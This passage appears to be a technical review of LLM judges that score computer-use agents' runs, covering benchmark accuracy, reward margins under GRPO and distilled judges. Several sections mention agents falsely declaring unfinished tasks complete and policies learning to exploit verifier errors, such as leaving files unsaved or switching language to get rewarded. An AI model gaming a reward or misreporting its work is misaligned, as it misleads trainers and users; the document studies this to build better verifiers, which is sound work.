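Results on OmniGUIRewardBench, the collection of 1,409 runs that Li and colleagues built to test OS-Themis, seem to contradict the finding that judges are lenient. In OSReward, Qwen3-VL-235B passed 99.1% of successful runs and 45% of failed ones. On OmniGUIRewardBench, where it judged each run from its last two screenshots, it passed 70.9% of successful runs and about 12% of failed ones (the latter calculated from its precision). GPT-5-mini's results differed even more, as it passed 93.8% of successful runs in OSReward and 2.9% in the two-screenshot test.

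Judges probably looked stricter on OmniGUIRewardBench because they had less evidence. In OSReward they had five screenshots and a full written account, while in OmniGUIRewardBench they had the last two screens, which often don't show whether a long task is complete. A cautious model will then fail the run. OmniGUIRewardBench also differs in using rules to label which runs succeeded, but this probably doesn't explain the strictness. Rules more often reject good work than accept failed work, and a judge that correctly passed a run the rules had rejected would appear too lenient, not too strict. Leniency therefore seems to depend on the prompt and the evidence as well as on the model.

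The results also depend on which runs are judged. The table gives the highest accuracy that a single judge or judging system reached in each study's main comparison, before any voting across models.

| Collection | Runs | Source of labels | Type of runs | Highest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSReward | 1,019 | People | Four platforms, up to 100 steps | 89.7 |
| OSReward, hard subset | 284 | People | Mostly runs that divided annotators | 69.7 |
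| CUARewardBench | 272 | People | OSWorld, under 25 steps, medium difficulty | 82.0 |
| CUAVerifierBench, Microsoft | 140 | People | Web, one agent | 81 |
| CUAVerifierBench, Browserbase | 106 | People | Web, one agent, few successes | 88 |
| OmniGUIRewardBench | 1,409 | Rules | Five platforms, about half successes | 88.0 |

These figures can't be used to rank the judges because each study used different models and runs. Lin and colleagues tested only open models from 2025. They also removed OSWorld tasks that no agent had solved and those that at least eight of their ten agent configurations had solved. This excluded many clear failures and easy successes, which would have raised the judges' scores if kept. But their 25-step limit also excluded the longest runs, which tend to be harder to judge.

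Human labels can also conflict, because researchers define success differently. If an agent buys the right product but adds a warranty the user didn't want, Rosset and colleagues count the run as a failure. Sun and colleagues could count it as a success and record the side effect in a separate rating of how closely the agent kept to the user's intent. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successes, and rejected eight under their own definition.

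The definition matters because judges are poor at noticing such side effects. When Sun and colleagues asked them to rate how well successful runs had kept to the user's intent, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 58.7%. A judge that gave every run the same rating would have scored 50%.

### Agreement with existing rules

Sun and colleagues also compared judges with the rules of three existing benchmarks. Every judge agreed with the rules most often on AndroidWorld's phone tasks, less often on WebArena's web tasks, and least often on OSWorld's desktop tasks. The best judges agreed with the rules on close to 90% of AndroidWorld runs and came within about six points of that on WebArena. On OSWorld, even the best disagreed with the rules on roughly a quarter of runs.

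Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in their paper on another verifier called VeriCUA, not the one by Wang and colleagues. They had Gemini 3 Flash judge each run in a single call. Its verdict matched the rule-based one on 78.4% of AndroidWorld runs, 73.4% of OSWorld runs and 71.6% of runs on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific desktop software. Of the runs that failed the rule-based check, it passed 15.4% on AndroidWorld, 27.9% on OSWorld and 24.8% on ScienceBoard.

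Average accuracy on OmniGUIRewardBench is highest on macOS, an apparent exception to the pattern. But only about 16 of its 77 macOS runs are successes, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would score 79.2%. GPT-5-mini got that score with the state-by-state design.

Some of the disagreement on desktop tasks comes from errors in the rules. In Sun and colleagues' OSWorld test, 88% of the disagreements were runs that a judge passed and the rules failed, and some of those runs may have been real successes. In Cui and colleagues' test on OSWorld-Verified, the rules wrongly failed about 9% of the Claude runs. A similar error rate in Sun and colleagues' test would explain a substantial part of the disagreement there, but not all of it.

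The length of desktop runs is probably another reason. On OSWorld runs of more than 16 steps, agreement fell from 76% to 57%, and judges passed 37% of the runs that had failed the rule-based check, up from 20%. Sun and colleagues explain that the last five screenshots can't confirm that a long task is complete. But adding more screenshots didn't consistently improve accuracy on OSReward, perhaps because they can also distract a judge, as Wan and colleagues found with a small model.

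## What a judge's mistakes do to training

Two judges with similar accuracy can affect training differently. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were about equally accurate, but GPT-4o was lenient and GPT-5.2 was strict. If used for training, GPT-4o would often reward failed attempts, while GPT-5.2 would more often withhold reward from an agent that had succeeded.

A judge that fails every run teaches the policy nothing, however accurate it is when most runs are failures.

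### The margin between recall and false accepts

Li and colleagues derive a better measure of a judge's value as a reward. Suppose the policy succeeds at a task with probability p. The judge passes a successful run with probability r (its recall) and a failed run with probability a (its false-accept rate). A run can earn a reward of 1 in two ways. It can succeed and pass, with probability pr, or fail and still pass, with probability (1 − p)a. The expected reward is therefore

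pr + (1 − p)a = a + (r − a)p

Training follows the gradient of this quantity, which is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises it fastest. If a and r are constants, only p depends on the parameters, so

gradient of expected reward = (r − a) × gradient of p

A perfect verifier would give the gradient of p itself. With an imperfect judge, the average update points the same way but is smaller.

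The multiplier r − a is the judge's margin, which equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. A perfect verifier has a margin of 1, and a judge that passes successes and failures equally often has a margin of 0. If the margin is negative, training makes the policy worse.

The next table applies the formula to the recall figures from Sun and colleagues. Its margins and precisions are calculated, not measured, and a judge's error rates on a benchmark may differ from its error rates on a particular policy's runs.

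| Judge and set of runs | Recall (%) | False-accept rate (%) | Margin | Precision if 10% of runs succeed (%) | Precision if 50% succeed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all runs | 91.1 | 11.1 | 0.80 | 48 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, hard runs | 69.8 | 30.3 | 0.40 | 20 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2, all runs | 73.0 | 7.8 | 0.65 | 51 | 90 |
| GPT-4o, all runs | 96.8 | 31.0 | 0.66 | 26 | 76 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, all runs | 99.8 | 53.7 | 0.46 | 17 | 65 |
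| Qwen3-VL-30B, hard runs | 98.8 | 98.5 | 0.003 | 10 | 50 |

Claude Opus 4.8 loses half its margin on the hard runs. Qwen3-VL-30B loses nearly all of its own, so a policy would learn almost nothing from its verdicts on those runs.

### Precision when successes are rare

The precision columns come from Bayes' rule:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)a)

A judge's precision falls when successes are rare, so it is lowest on the tasks that the policy still fails most often. Suppose Claude Opus 4.8 judges 1,000 runs, of which 100 succeeded. If its error rates are the same as on the full set, it passes about 91 of the successes and 100 of the 900 failures, so slightly more than half of the positive rewards go to failed runs.

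GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o have almost the same margin, but at a 10% success rate GPT-5.2 has about twice the precision. Li and colleagues argue that precision should take priority once recall is high enough. Their formula doesn't fully support this, because it makes the average update depend only on the margin. The argument for precision must therefore depend on a factor not in the formula, such as how GRPO scales rewards or a tendency for the judge to pass the same kind of failure repeatedly.

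They also work out when a stricter judge is worth having. If a change to the judge lowers its false-accept rate a by Δ and its recall r by δ, the margin r − a rises whenever Δ > δ, and precision rises whenever rΔ > aδ. The second condition is weaker when r > a, so a stricter judge can gain precision while losing margin.

Going by the published precision and recall, adding a fault-finding Reviewer to OS-Themis cut the false-accept rate from 14.6% to 6.3% but also lowered recall from 88.4% to 82.3%. The margin between recall and the false-accept rate rose only from 0.74 to 0.76. But if 10% of runs succeeded, precision would rise from 40% to 59%.

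### Wrong verdicts in a GRPO group

With a correct verifier, a group of eight failed attempts produces no update. If the judge wrongly passes one of them, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single real success would get, and the other seven get −0.38. The update makes the policy more likely to repeat the passed attempt and less likely to repeat the other seven, some of which may have come closer to completing the task.

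A judge's false accepts could often train the policy on groups of attempts that all failed. Suppose the policy succeeds 10% of the time, the judge has Claude Opus 4.8's false-accept rate of 11.1%, and its errors are independent. In groups of eight attempts, all eight would fail in 43% of groups, and the judge would pass at least one attempt in 61% of those. About a third of all the groups that change the policy would contain no success.

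If a judge's false accepts are spread randomly across failed runs, the resulting updates largely cancel out over many groups, because every kind of failure is equally likely to be rewarded. They add noise and slow training. But if the judge regularly passes runs in which the agent changed a document's title without saving the file, the updates keep reinforcing the same mistake, and the policy learns to leave files unsaved.

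False rejects mainly make rewards sparser. If a group of eight attempts contains one success and the judge rejects it, all eight rewards are 0 and the group doesn't change the policy. At a 10% success rate, a perfect verifier rewards at least one success in 57% of groups. That falls to 37% for a verifier with no false accepts and 55.9% recall, which is the recall Lù and colleagues measured for the rules of web benchmarks. A trainer can compensate by using more compute to run more attempts.

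False rejects can also mislead the policy. If a group has two successes and the judge passes only one, the rejected success gets −0.38, the same as the real failures. A lone false reject has the largest effect on tasks the policy usually completes. If all eight attempts succeed and the judge rejects one, that run gets −2.65. A lone false accept, by contrast, has its largest effect on tasks the policy usually fails.

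### The theory that noise only slows learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend the margin to GRPO, using code generation as their test case. In a large group, the average advantage of a successful attempt exceeds that of a failed one by

(r − a) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the judged rewards. Dividing by σ changes the size of the update but not its direction. In their model, a policy with any positive margin eventually reaches the same performance as it would with a perfect verifier. A margin of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. At a margin of zero the policy drifts, and below zero it gets steadily worse.

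To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem. Unit tests supplied the correct verdicts, which the researchers then flipped at random at set rates. They ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| False-accept rate (%) | False-reject rate (%) | Margin | Problems solved after training (%) |
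|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0 | 70 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| 60 | 50 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The results support the prediction about the sign of the margin. Every noisy run was below the noise-free one when Rad and colleagues stopped training after 1,410 steps, and they leave open whether noisy training eventually catches up.

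In the two settings with a margin of 0.3, false accepts also hurt training more than false rejects. GRPO's scaling could explain part of this difference. For groups of eight at a 13% success rate, the average gap in advantage between successes and failures works out to 0.75 with only the false rejects and 0.60 with only the false accepts. Above a 50% success rate, the gap is smaller with the false rejects. This fits another prediction of their theory, that false rejects slow the final stage of learning.

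When training includes a KL penalty, a term that discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, the theory predicts that noise lowers final performance however long training lasts. The policy settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a smaller margin puts that balance closer to the starting point. Li and colleagues turned the penalty off in their main experiments with GUI agents but used a small one in a larger run.

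### Experiments in mathematics and code

Most experiments on noisy verifiers concern mathematics or code. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifier errors and conclude that nobody has studied agentic verification in training. Researchers have trained GUI agents on judges' verdicts, but the experiments described so far compare one judge with another and don't vary the error rates in a controlled way. The evidence is also mostly limited to Qwen models, which were used in 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy.

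Some policies tolerate a lot of random noise. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a test set, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although the margin of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

Tolerance also depends on where the errors fall. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes coding experiments in which the noise affected whole groups of attempts. With 15% of groups affected, the best score was 0.816, against 0.814 without noise. Peak rewards differed significantly from the noise-free ones at 25% and 30% but not at 15%, though this doesn't prove that 15% noise is harmless. According to Gupta and Joshi, flipping 10% of individual rewards in the same study lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points.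 Errors in individual rewards are closer to those of a trajectory judge, which scores each run separately. In groups of eight, independent errors at a 10% rate would put at least one error in 57% of groups.

Training with real model verifiers can go worse than the theory of random errors predicts. In the same study, training with a 4-billion-parameter verifier reached a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter one. In another experiment in the survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A judge that is 81% accurate would normally have a positive margin, so the theory predicts slow improvement.

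False accepts don't always harm training, however. In one coding study in the survey, incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed performance on separate problems. The incorrect programs that passed didn't become more common over 800 training steps. False rejects can also do lasting harm. In a mathematics study, fixing a rule's false rejects raised the final score from 51.8% to 54.5%.

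### Errors that depend on what the policy does

The reassuring theory assumes that every failed run has the same chance of passing, and every successful run the same chance of rejection. The policy can then earn more reward only by succeeding more often. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes this assumption for rule-based verifiers, which are usually deterministic and so repeat the same mistake on the same answer. It also attributes some earlier findings of robustness to labels that were counted as wrong but were actually correct. Gupta and Joshi report that when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

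A learned judge's errors are only partly random. The judges Sun and colleagues tested tended to fail on the same hard runs, so the chance of an error depends on what happens in the run, and the policy influences what happens.

The gradient formula shows why this matters. If a and r change with the policy's behaviour, the gradient of the expected reward gains two terms:

(r − a) × gradient of p + (1 − p) × gradient of a + p × gradient of r

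The middle term pushes the policy towards failures that the judge is more likely to pass. It matters most when successes are rare, because 1 − p is close to 1. Training can therefore move partly in the wrong direction even if the judge's margin stays large and positive throughout.

The last term pushes the policy towards successes that the verifier accepts, which can be harmless or just odd. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi mention, a policy learned to answer in Chinese because the verifier rejected English answers. They find that false accepts are more dangerous when the policy can learn to trigger them, even if such errors are rare at first.

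Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may drift as the policy changes. Their equations allow for this, but their experiments kept the rates fixed and so didn't test drift, the case that matters most for a learned judge.

Li and colleagues provide indirect evidence about GUI agents. On the Android runs in their benchmark, OS-Themis with an 8B model was 85.6% accurate, while a 235B model judging from the last two screenshots was 82.5% accurate. The judges' precision and recall imply that OS-Themis passed 79% of successes and 7% of failures, compared with 90% and 26% for the two-screenshot judge. Training with OS-Themis raised a 4B agent's AndroidWorld score from 45.3% to 50.9%, while training with the other judge raised it to 46.1%. This fits the view that false accepts do more harm than false rejects, but OS-Themis also had the larger margin between the two pass rates (0.72 against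 0.64), and the trained agents differed by only five or six of 116 tasks.

### Correcting for known error rates

A trainer who knows a judge's error rates can reverse the formula for expected reward. If the rates are right, the corrected reward

(judged reward − a) / (r − a)

equals the true reward on average. At Claude Opus 4.8's rates for the full set, a pass becomes 1.11 and a fail becomes −0.14. At Qwen3-VL-30B's rates for the hard runs, they become 5 and −328, so chance differences between batches would swamp the signal.

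In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), Cai, Wang and colleagues tested a correction of this kind with GRPO on reasoning tasks. They also tested a correction that needs only the false-reject rate, which they estimated during training by sending some rejected answers to a second checker. This correction was more stable under heavy noise. Both corrections have to be applied after GRPO calculates the advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise undo them. Gupta and Joshi put the gains with real verifiers at 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

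Neither correction handles errors that depend on the policy's behaviour. The correction that needs only the false-reject rate failed when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. To use either correction with a GUI judge, a trainer would have to measure the judge's errors against correct labels for a sample of the policy's current runs, and repeat the measurement as the policy changed.

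## Distilling step-level judgments into a small model

The most accurate judges cost too much to score every attempt in a training run. In OSReward, Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run, with 200 updates that each use 16 tasks and 16 attempts per task, would need 51,200 judgments. These would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B, a small judge they trained. The Claude figure may be too low, since they also report that judging OSReward's 1,019 runs once with Claude Opus 4.8 costs about $100, and at that rate 51,200 judgments would cost about $5,000. CUA-Gym's training run needed 40 times as many verdicts, which would cost roughly $160,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,700 with OS-Shepherd-9B.

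Developers can use distillation to make a judge that takes little compute to run. Large models, called teachers, judge many recorded runs, and a small model, the student, learns to reproduce their output. OS-Shepherd-9B learned to give verdicts on whole runs. SeekJudge-9B, by Wan and colleagues, also learned to label every step, which is harder to do well and to check.

Wan and colleagues compared the cost of four judges on the same 43 runs, pricing small open models at $0.04 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. SeekJudge was the cheapest at every run length. They assumed that text a small model had already processed in the same case was free to process again, which logs from their own servers support. This assumption favours SeekJudge and OS-Themis, which reread the same record many times, but doesn't help CUAJudge.

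### From 20 labelled runs to 45,416 training samples

SeekJudge's training data depends on very little human labelling. Wan and colleagues produced it in five steps:

1. A person labelled about 20 runs, giving each run seven scores and each step a class.
2. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used these runs to improve the prompt that defines success for DeepSeek-V3.2, the teacher in the Seek role. It read the cases where the labels went wrong and revised the prompt. A second search improved the prompt that tells Seek what to ask and when to stop. For that search, the standard was a set of progress descriptions that Codex had written for about 1,000 runs.
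3. The teachers judged 11,094 recorded runs of 10,905 tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 played Seek, and Gemini 3.0 Flash played SeekJudge's other three roles.
4. The system recorded what each of the four components received and what it produced.
5. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 45,416 samples from these records, so that one model could play all four roles.

About 36% of the runs came from Android, 32% from Windows, 14% each from Ubuntu and macOS, and 5% from the web. Fine-tuning took about 41 hours on eight GPUs. It changed only the language part of the model and left the image encoder unchanged, so the student could learn what to look for and how to weigh it, but not how to detect details the encoder misses.

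The student also works in fewer stages than its teachers. DeepSeek-V3.2 first explored a run and then scored it under separate prompts, while the student learned to give its scores as soon as it finishes exploring.

There were more than 500 machine-labelled runs for every run the person labelled. The method therefore needs little human labelling, but one person's idea of a redundant step or a completed task, as expressed in a prompt, affects the whole dataset.

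### Turning labels into a reward

The judge assigns each step to one of nine classes, each with a fixed, hand-chosen score. The last column shows which classes count as errors in the comparison between the judge and human labels.

| Class | When it applies | Score | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | The step completes part of the task | +0.15 | No |
| Correct decision | The agent picks the right option where this takes icon recognition or knowledge of the application | +0.10 | No |
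| Error correction | The step reverses an earlier wrong action | +0.05 | No |
| Neutral | The step belongs to a correct route and fits no other class | 0 | No |
| Off path | The step is a detour or part of a wrong strategy | −0.05 | No |
| Missed correction | The agent continues past a clear sign of a problem | −0.05 | No |
| Meaningless | The agent needlessly repeats an action whose result it has already seen | −0.05 | Yes |
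| Wrong action | The step makes the final result wrong, or a later step uses its wrong result | −0.15 | Yes |
| False claim | The agent declares an unfinished task complete, and no earlier wrong action caused the failure | −0.15 | Yes |

The judge also scores the whole run on the seven points listed earlier, including the goal's infeasibility and ambiguity. The prompt for these scores includes rules against common mistakes. Under these rules, an agent's claim of success isn't positive evidence by itself, and an action on the wrong target doesn't count as progress, however well the agent carried it out. A clumsy route isn't evidence that the outcome was wrong.

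A regressor, a small statistical model made of 200 shallow decision trees, combines these scores. It outputs a trajectory score between 0 and 1, and a constraint prevents this score from falling when any of the seven scores improves. For pass-or-fail verdicts, Wan and colleagues set the threshold at 0.374, which maximises the difference between recall and the false-accept rate.

In reinforcement learning, the regressor leaves out infeasibility and ambiguity because they are the same for every attempt at a task, and it uses a separate fit to rule-based labels. The reward for a run of N steps is then

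R = S + (2/N) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)

where S is the trajectory score and s₁ to s_N are the step scores. The researchers chose the weight of 2 before training and tried no other value.

Suppose a user asks an agent to make the title of a slide bold and save the presentation. The table shows two invented attempts.

| Step | First attempt | Score | Second attempt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the wrong menu (off path) | −0.05 | Selects the title (neutral) | 0 |
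| 2 | Selects the title (neutral) | 0 | Makes it bold (milestone) | +0.15 |
| 3 | Makes it bold (milestone) | +0.15 | Declares the task done (false claim) | −0.15 |
| 4 | Saves the file (milestone) | +0.15 | | |
| 5 | Declares the task done (neutral) | 0 | | |

The first attempt's step scores add up to 0.25, so their mean is 0.05. If its trajectory score is 0.90, its reward is 0.90 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.00. The second attempt's step scores add up to 0, so if its trajectory score is 0.35, its reward is also 0.35.

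The step scores can raise or lower the reward by at most 0.30, so the trajectory score usually matters more. GRPO also gives every step in a run the same advantage. If the first attempt gets a positive advantage, training reinforces opening the wrong menu as much as saving the file. The step labels therefore affect a run's total reward but don't assign credit to particular actions. Wan and colleagues call this a weak form of process reward. They also tested a version that gives each step its own advantage, but it brought no consistent gain.

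Averaging the step scores prevents an agent from raising its reward just by adding steps, but it also shrinks the penalty for a wrong action as the number of steps grows. If the other steps are neutral, one wrong action lowers the reward by 0.10 over three steps but by only 0.02 over 15.

A continuous reward also gives the policy something to learn from when every attempt in a group fails, because the rewards will usually differ slightly. This helps if the highest-scoring attempt came closest to succeeding. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so if seven attempts score 0.30 and one scores 0.31, that one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had scored 1.00. In such groups, a tiny error by the judge can determine the direction of the update.

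### CUAStepBench and the accuracy of step labels

Wan and colleagues tested the step labels on CUAStepBench, their set of 278 runs across 177 applications. Humans marked each of its 5,634 steps as correct or wrong. A step counts as wrong only if it harms the final result or a later step uses its wrong result, so a detour counts as correct if the agent recovers from it.

The researchers kept runs on which SeekJudge, using its teacher models, had little confidence in either success or failure. One annotator checked every label twice. Codex then flagged 51 labels as suspicious, and two annotators reviewed them, corrected 12 and discarded seven cases they couldn't settle. An independent expert who reviewed all 278 runs without seeing the labels judged 80.9% of the outcomes correctly. This figure covers only outcomes, so it doesn't show how well a second person would reproduce the step labels.

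About 500 steps, or 9%, are wrong, so a judge that called every step correct would be 91% accurate. The researchers therefore measure how well judges find the wrong steps. The next table also includes two results from Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*. They ran the open model Qwen3.6-27B in both SeekJudge's framework and their own. CUAJudge and OS-Themis don't label steps, so Wan and colleagues gave them SeekJudge's step prompt.

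| Framework | Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash | 48.7 | 43.0 | 45.7 |
| Adaptive groups | Qwen3.6-27B | 30.6 | 57.2 | 39.9 |
| SeekJudge | SeekJudge-9B | 44.5 | 33.1 | 38.0 |
| CUAJudge | GPT-5-mini | 49.5 | 30.6 | 37.9 |
| SeekJudge | Qwen3.6-27B | 44.0 | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| SeekJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.4 | 20.4 | 27.3 |
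| CUAJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7 | 12.6 | 21.2 |
| OS-Themis | Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.0 | 14.2 | 15.5 |

SeekJudge-9B scores 7.7 points below the large-model version, which uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But SeekJudge-9B's training data came from the older DeepSeek-V3.2, so the gap between the student and its actual teacher could be smaller or larger than 7.7 points.

The step labels are poor in absolute terms. SeekJudge-9B's figures imply that it flagged about 370 steps as wrong, of which about 165 actually were, and missed about 335 other wrong steps. A flagged step is therefore more likely to be correct than wrong. But it is about five times as likely to be wrong as a step picked at random, so a person looking for the cause of a failure could usefully start with the flagged steps.

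A missing flag is much less informative, since about 6% of unflagged steps are wrong, compared with 9% of all steps. A trainer shouldn't treat the unflagged steps of a failed run as good examples. Labels this noisy are better used to slightly adjust the whole run's reward, as in SeekJudge, than to strongly reward or penalize each action. Averaging over a run's steps reduces random errors but can't remove a mistake the judge makes every time.

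F1 also hides a large difference between SeekJudge-9B and the framework of Shang and colleagues, whose scores are within two points of each other. SeekJudge-9B wrongly flags about 4% of correct steps, while the other framework wrongly flags about 13% but finds far more of the wrong steps. If a false alarm means penalising a good action, someone training an agent might prefer SeekJudge-9B despite its lower recall.

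CUAStepBench tests only part of the reward. Its human labels separate correct steps from wrong ones but don't identify milestones or difficult decisions. The benchmark counts both milestones (+0.15) and neutral steps (0) as correct, although the difference between them can matter as much to the reward as the difference between a neutral step and a wrong action.

### How much the training contributed

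SeekJudge-9B beats an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B by 10.7 points at finding wrong steps and by 2.9 points at judging outcomes (74.2% F1 against 71.3%). Some of that advantage may come from its newer starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, rather than from the distillation. The best test of the distillation would be to run Qwen3.5-9B in SeekJudge's four roles before and after fine-tuning, but Wan and colleagues report an untrained baseline only for Qwen3-VL-8B.

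With no training as a judge, Qwen3.6-27B scored 36.3% on steps, only 1.7 points below SeekJudge-9B. It has three times as many parameters, so matching it with a 9B model would still save compute. But the comparison suggests that a recent model can reach much of SeekJudge-9B's step score with SeekJudge's prompts alone.

The effect on leniency is clearer. On AgentRewardBench, the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B had 46.3% precision and 90.1% recall, while SeekJudge-9B had 74.2% precision and 79.2% recall. Both used the same regressor and threshold, so the difference comes from the models' scores.

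Wan and colleagues fitted this regressor to the labels of all three benchmarks on which they report results, which might have inflated SeekJudge's scores. When they scored each run with a regressor fitted without that run's label, F1 on AgentRewardBench fell only from 76.6% to 75.9%, and F1 on CUAStepBench rose from 74.2% to 75.8%. In the least favourable test, a regressor fitted only to AgentRewardBench reached an F1 of 70.1% on CUAStepBench. The regressor has just seven inputs, which limits its capacity to memorise individual runs.

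### OS-Shepherd's labels from agreement

OS-Shepherd learns only from verdicts on whole runs, so it doesn't need step labels. Sun and colleagues collected runs by agents from five model families and added runs from public collections. Several strong judges assessed the runs using different numbers of screenshots, producing about 322,000 judgments. The researchers kept only the roughly 85% of runs on which the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented.

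The resulting training set has about 96,600 samples, each with a verdict and a judge's written reasoning. Most of the reasoning comes from one strong judge because freely mixing judges' styles had made early training unstable. When that judge disagreed with the final label, the researchers used reasoning from another judge that agreed with the label.

The first stage of training taught the model to imitate these judgments. The second stage used GRPO on false successes, runs in which the agent claimed to have finished but had failed. The model already judged many of these correctly on some tries and wrongly on others, which gave GRPO the mix of rewards it needs.

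Sun and colleagues tested each model before and after training on OSReward's human-labelled runs.

| Model | All runs: accuracy (%) | All runs: success recall (%) | All runs: fail recall (%) | All runs: balanced accuracy (%) | Hard runs: accuracy (%) | Hard runs: balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 76.7 | 98.9 | 59.9 | 79.4 | 39.4 | 55.9 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 60.2 | 61.9 |
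| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained | 82.2 | 92.4 | 74.5 | 83.5 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6 | 85.0 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

This comparison uses the same model before and after training, so it is much clearer evidence about distillation than SeekJudge's baseline. The 9B model became much less lenient. If only 10% of an agent's attempts succeeded, the model's error rates on the full set imply that the share of positive rewards going to real successes would rise from about 22% before training to 41% after.

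On the hard runs, which are mostly failures, accuracy rose by 20.8 points but balanced accuracy by only 6.0. On three other benchmarks, OS-Shepherd also caught more failures than general open models did, but Sun and colleagues report that balanced accuracy stayed roughly flat. On those benchmarks, training mainly made the judge stricter and did less to help it tell successes from failures. Sun and colleagues tested only the finished models there, so it is unclear how much the GRPO stage contributed.

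The larger student gained little from its extra parameters. Its balanced accuracy was 2.4 points higher on the hard runs and slightly lower on the full set.

Wan and colleagues used CUAStepBench to compare SeekJudge-9B and OS-Shepherd-9B, which both started from Qwen3.5-9B. On outcomes, OS-Shepherd-9B had higher precision (74.2% against 68.6%), while SeekJudge-9B had higher recall (80.8% against 63.4%) and F1 (74.2% against 68.4%). SeekJudge's developers designed the benchmark and chose its runs, so the comparison isn't neutral. A trainer who most wants to avoid rewarding failures could reasonably choose OS-Shepherd-9B, although it doesn't label steps.

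### Other ways to get step labels

*SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained an earlier judge to find only the first mistake in a run. The judge was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on 860 Chrome runs that GPT-4o had labelled, all of them runs where GPT-4o's verdict matched OSWorld's rules. The training data also included 1,000 descriptions by GPT-4o of how the screen changed after an action.

The judge, called the World State Model, reports whether a run succeeded, where redundant steps began and which step contained the first error. SEAgent derives step labels from this report. If a run fails at step 6, steps 1 to 5 count as correct and step 6 as wrong, while later steps get no label. Training then encourages the correct actions and discourages the wrong one.

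On OSWorld's professional and office software, none of which appeared in its training data, the World State Model had a precision of 69.3%, compared with 70.4% for GPT-4o and 23.5% for the untrained 7B model. Leaving out the screen-change descriptions lowered the trained model's precision to 65.0%. Sun and colleagues used this judge in a process that also generated new tasks and combined several specialist agents. The process raised an agent's success rate on five applications from 11.3% to 34.5%.

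The judge was much weaker on individual steps. Shang and colleagues report that it correctly classified 54.9% of the labelled steps in CUARewardBench. The published percentages imply that about 53% of those steps are good, so a judge that approved every step would be right nearly as often. The way the training data was filtered may explain part of this, because OSWorld's rules can confirm that a run failed but not that GPT-4o identified the right step as the first error.

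People can supply the step labels directly. According to Shang and colleagues, GUI-Shepherd (Chen and colleagues, 2025) learns both step scores and written reasons from human annotations. This avoids copying another model's mistakes, but it takes many hours of human work. OSReward's 1,019 runs took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per run, mostly for verdicts on whole runs. At the same rate, SeekJudge's 11,094 runs would take about 8,700 hours.

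OS-Oracle (Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for critic models that work on several platforms. Wan and colleagues note that its benchmark labels 738 actions that the agent has proposed but not carried out. A critic that judges actions in advance could prevent a bad click, but it has to predict the result. SeekJudge can instead use later screenshots to determine what an action led to.

Shang and colleagues use Qwen3.6-27B as the judge without training it, giving it a different prompt for each task. The model first divides a run into groups of steps that pursue the same subgoal, such as finding a settings page. It then rates each action on whether it worked and whether it helped the subgoal, and rates each group on whether it helped the overall task. A fixed table turns each pair of ratings into a score from 0 to 1, and the step's reward is the action's score multiplied by the group's.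 For example, an efficient, successful action (0.8) in a group that only explored (0.4) gets a reward of 0.32.

This method was 81.3% accurate on the labelled steps in CUARewardBench. The same model scored 67.3% and 70.8% with two standard prompts, and GPT-5 scored up to 77.7%. Treating the whole run as one group lowered accuracy to 75.7%, and dividing it into windows of five screenshots lowered it to 73.7%. Part of the gain therefore comes from the grouping, which involves no training. An agent trained with both these step rewards and the rule-based outcome reward had an average success rate of 34.5% on three OSWorld applications, compared with 30.4% for the outcome reward alone.

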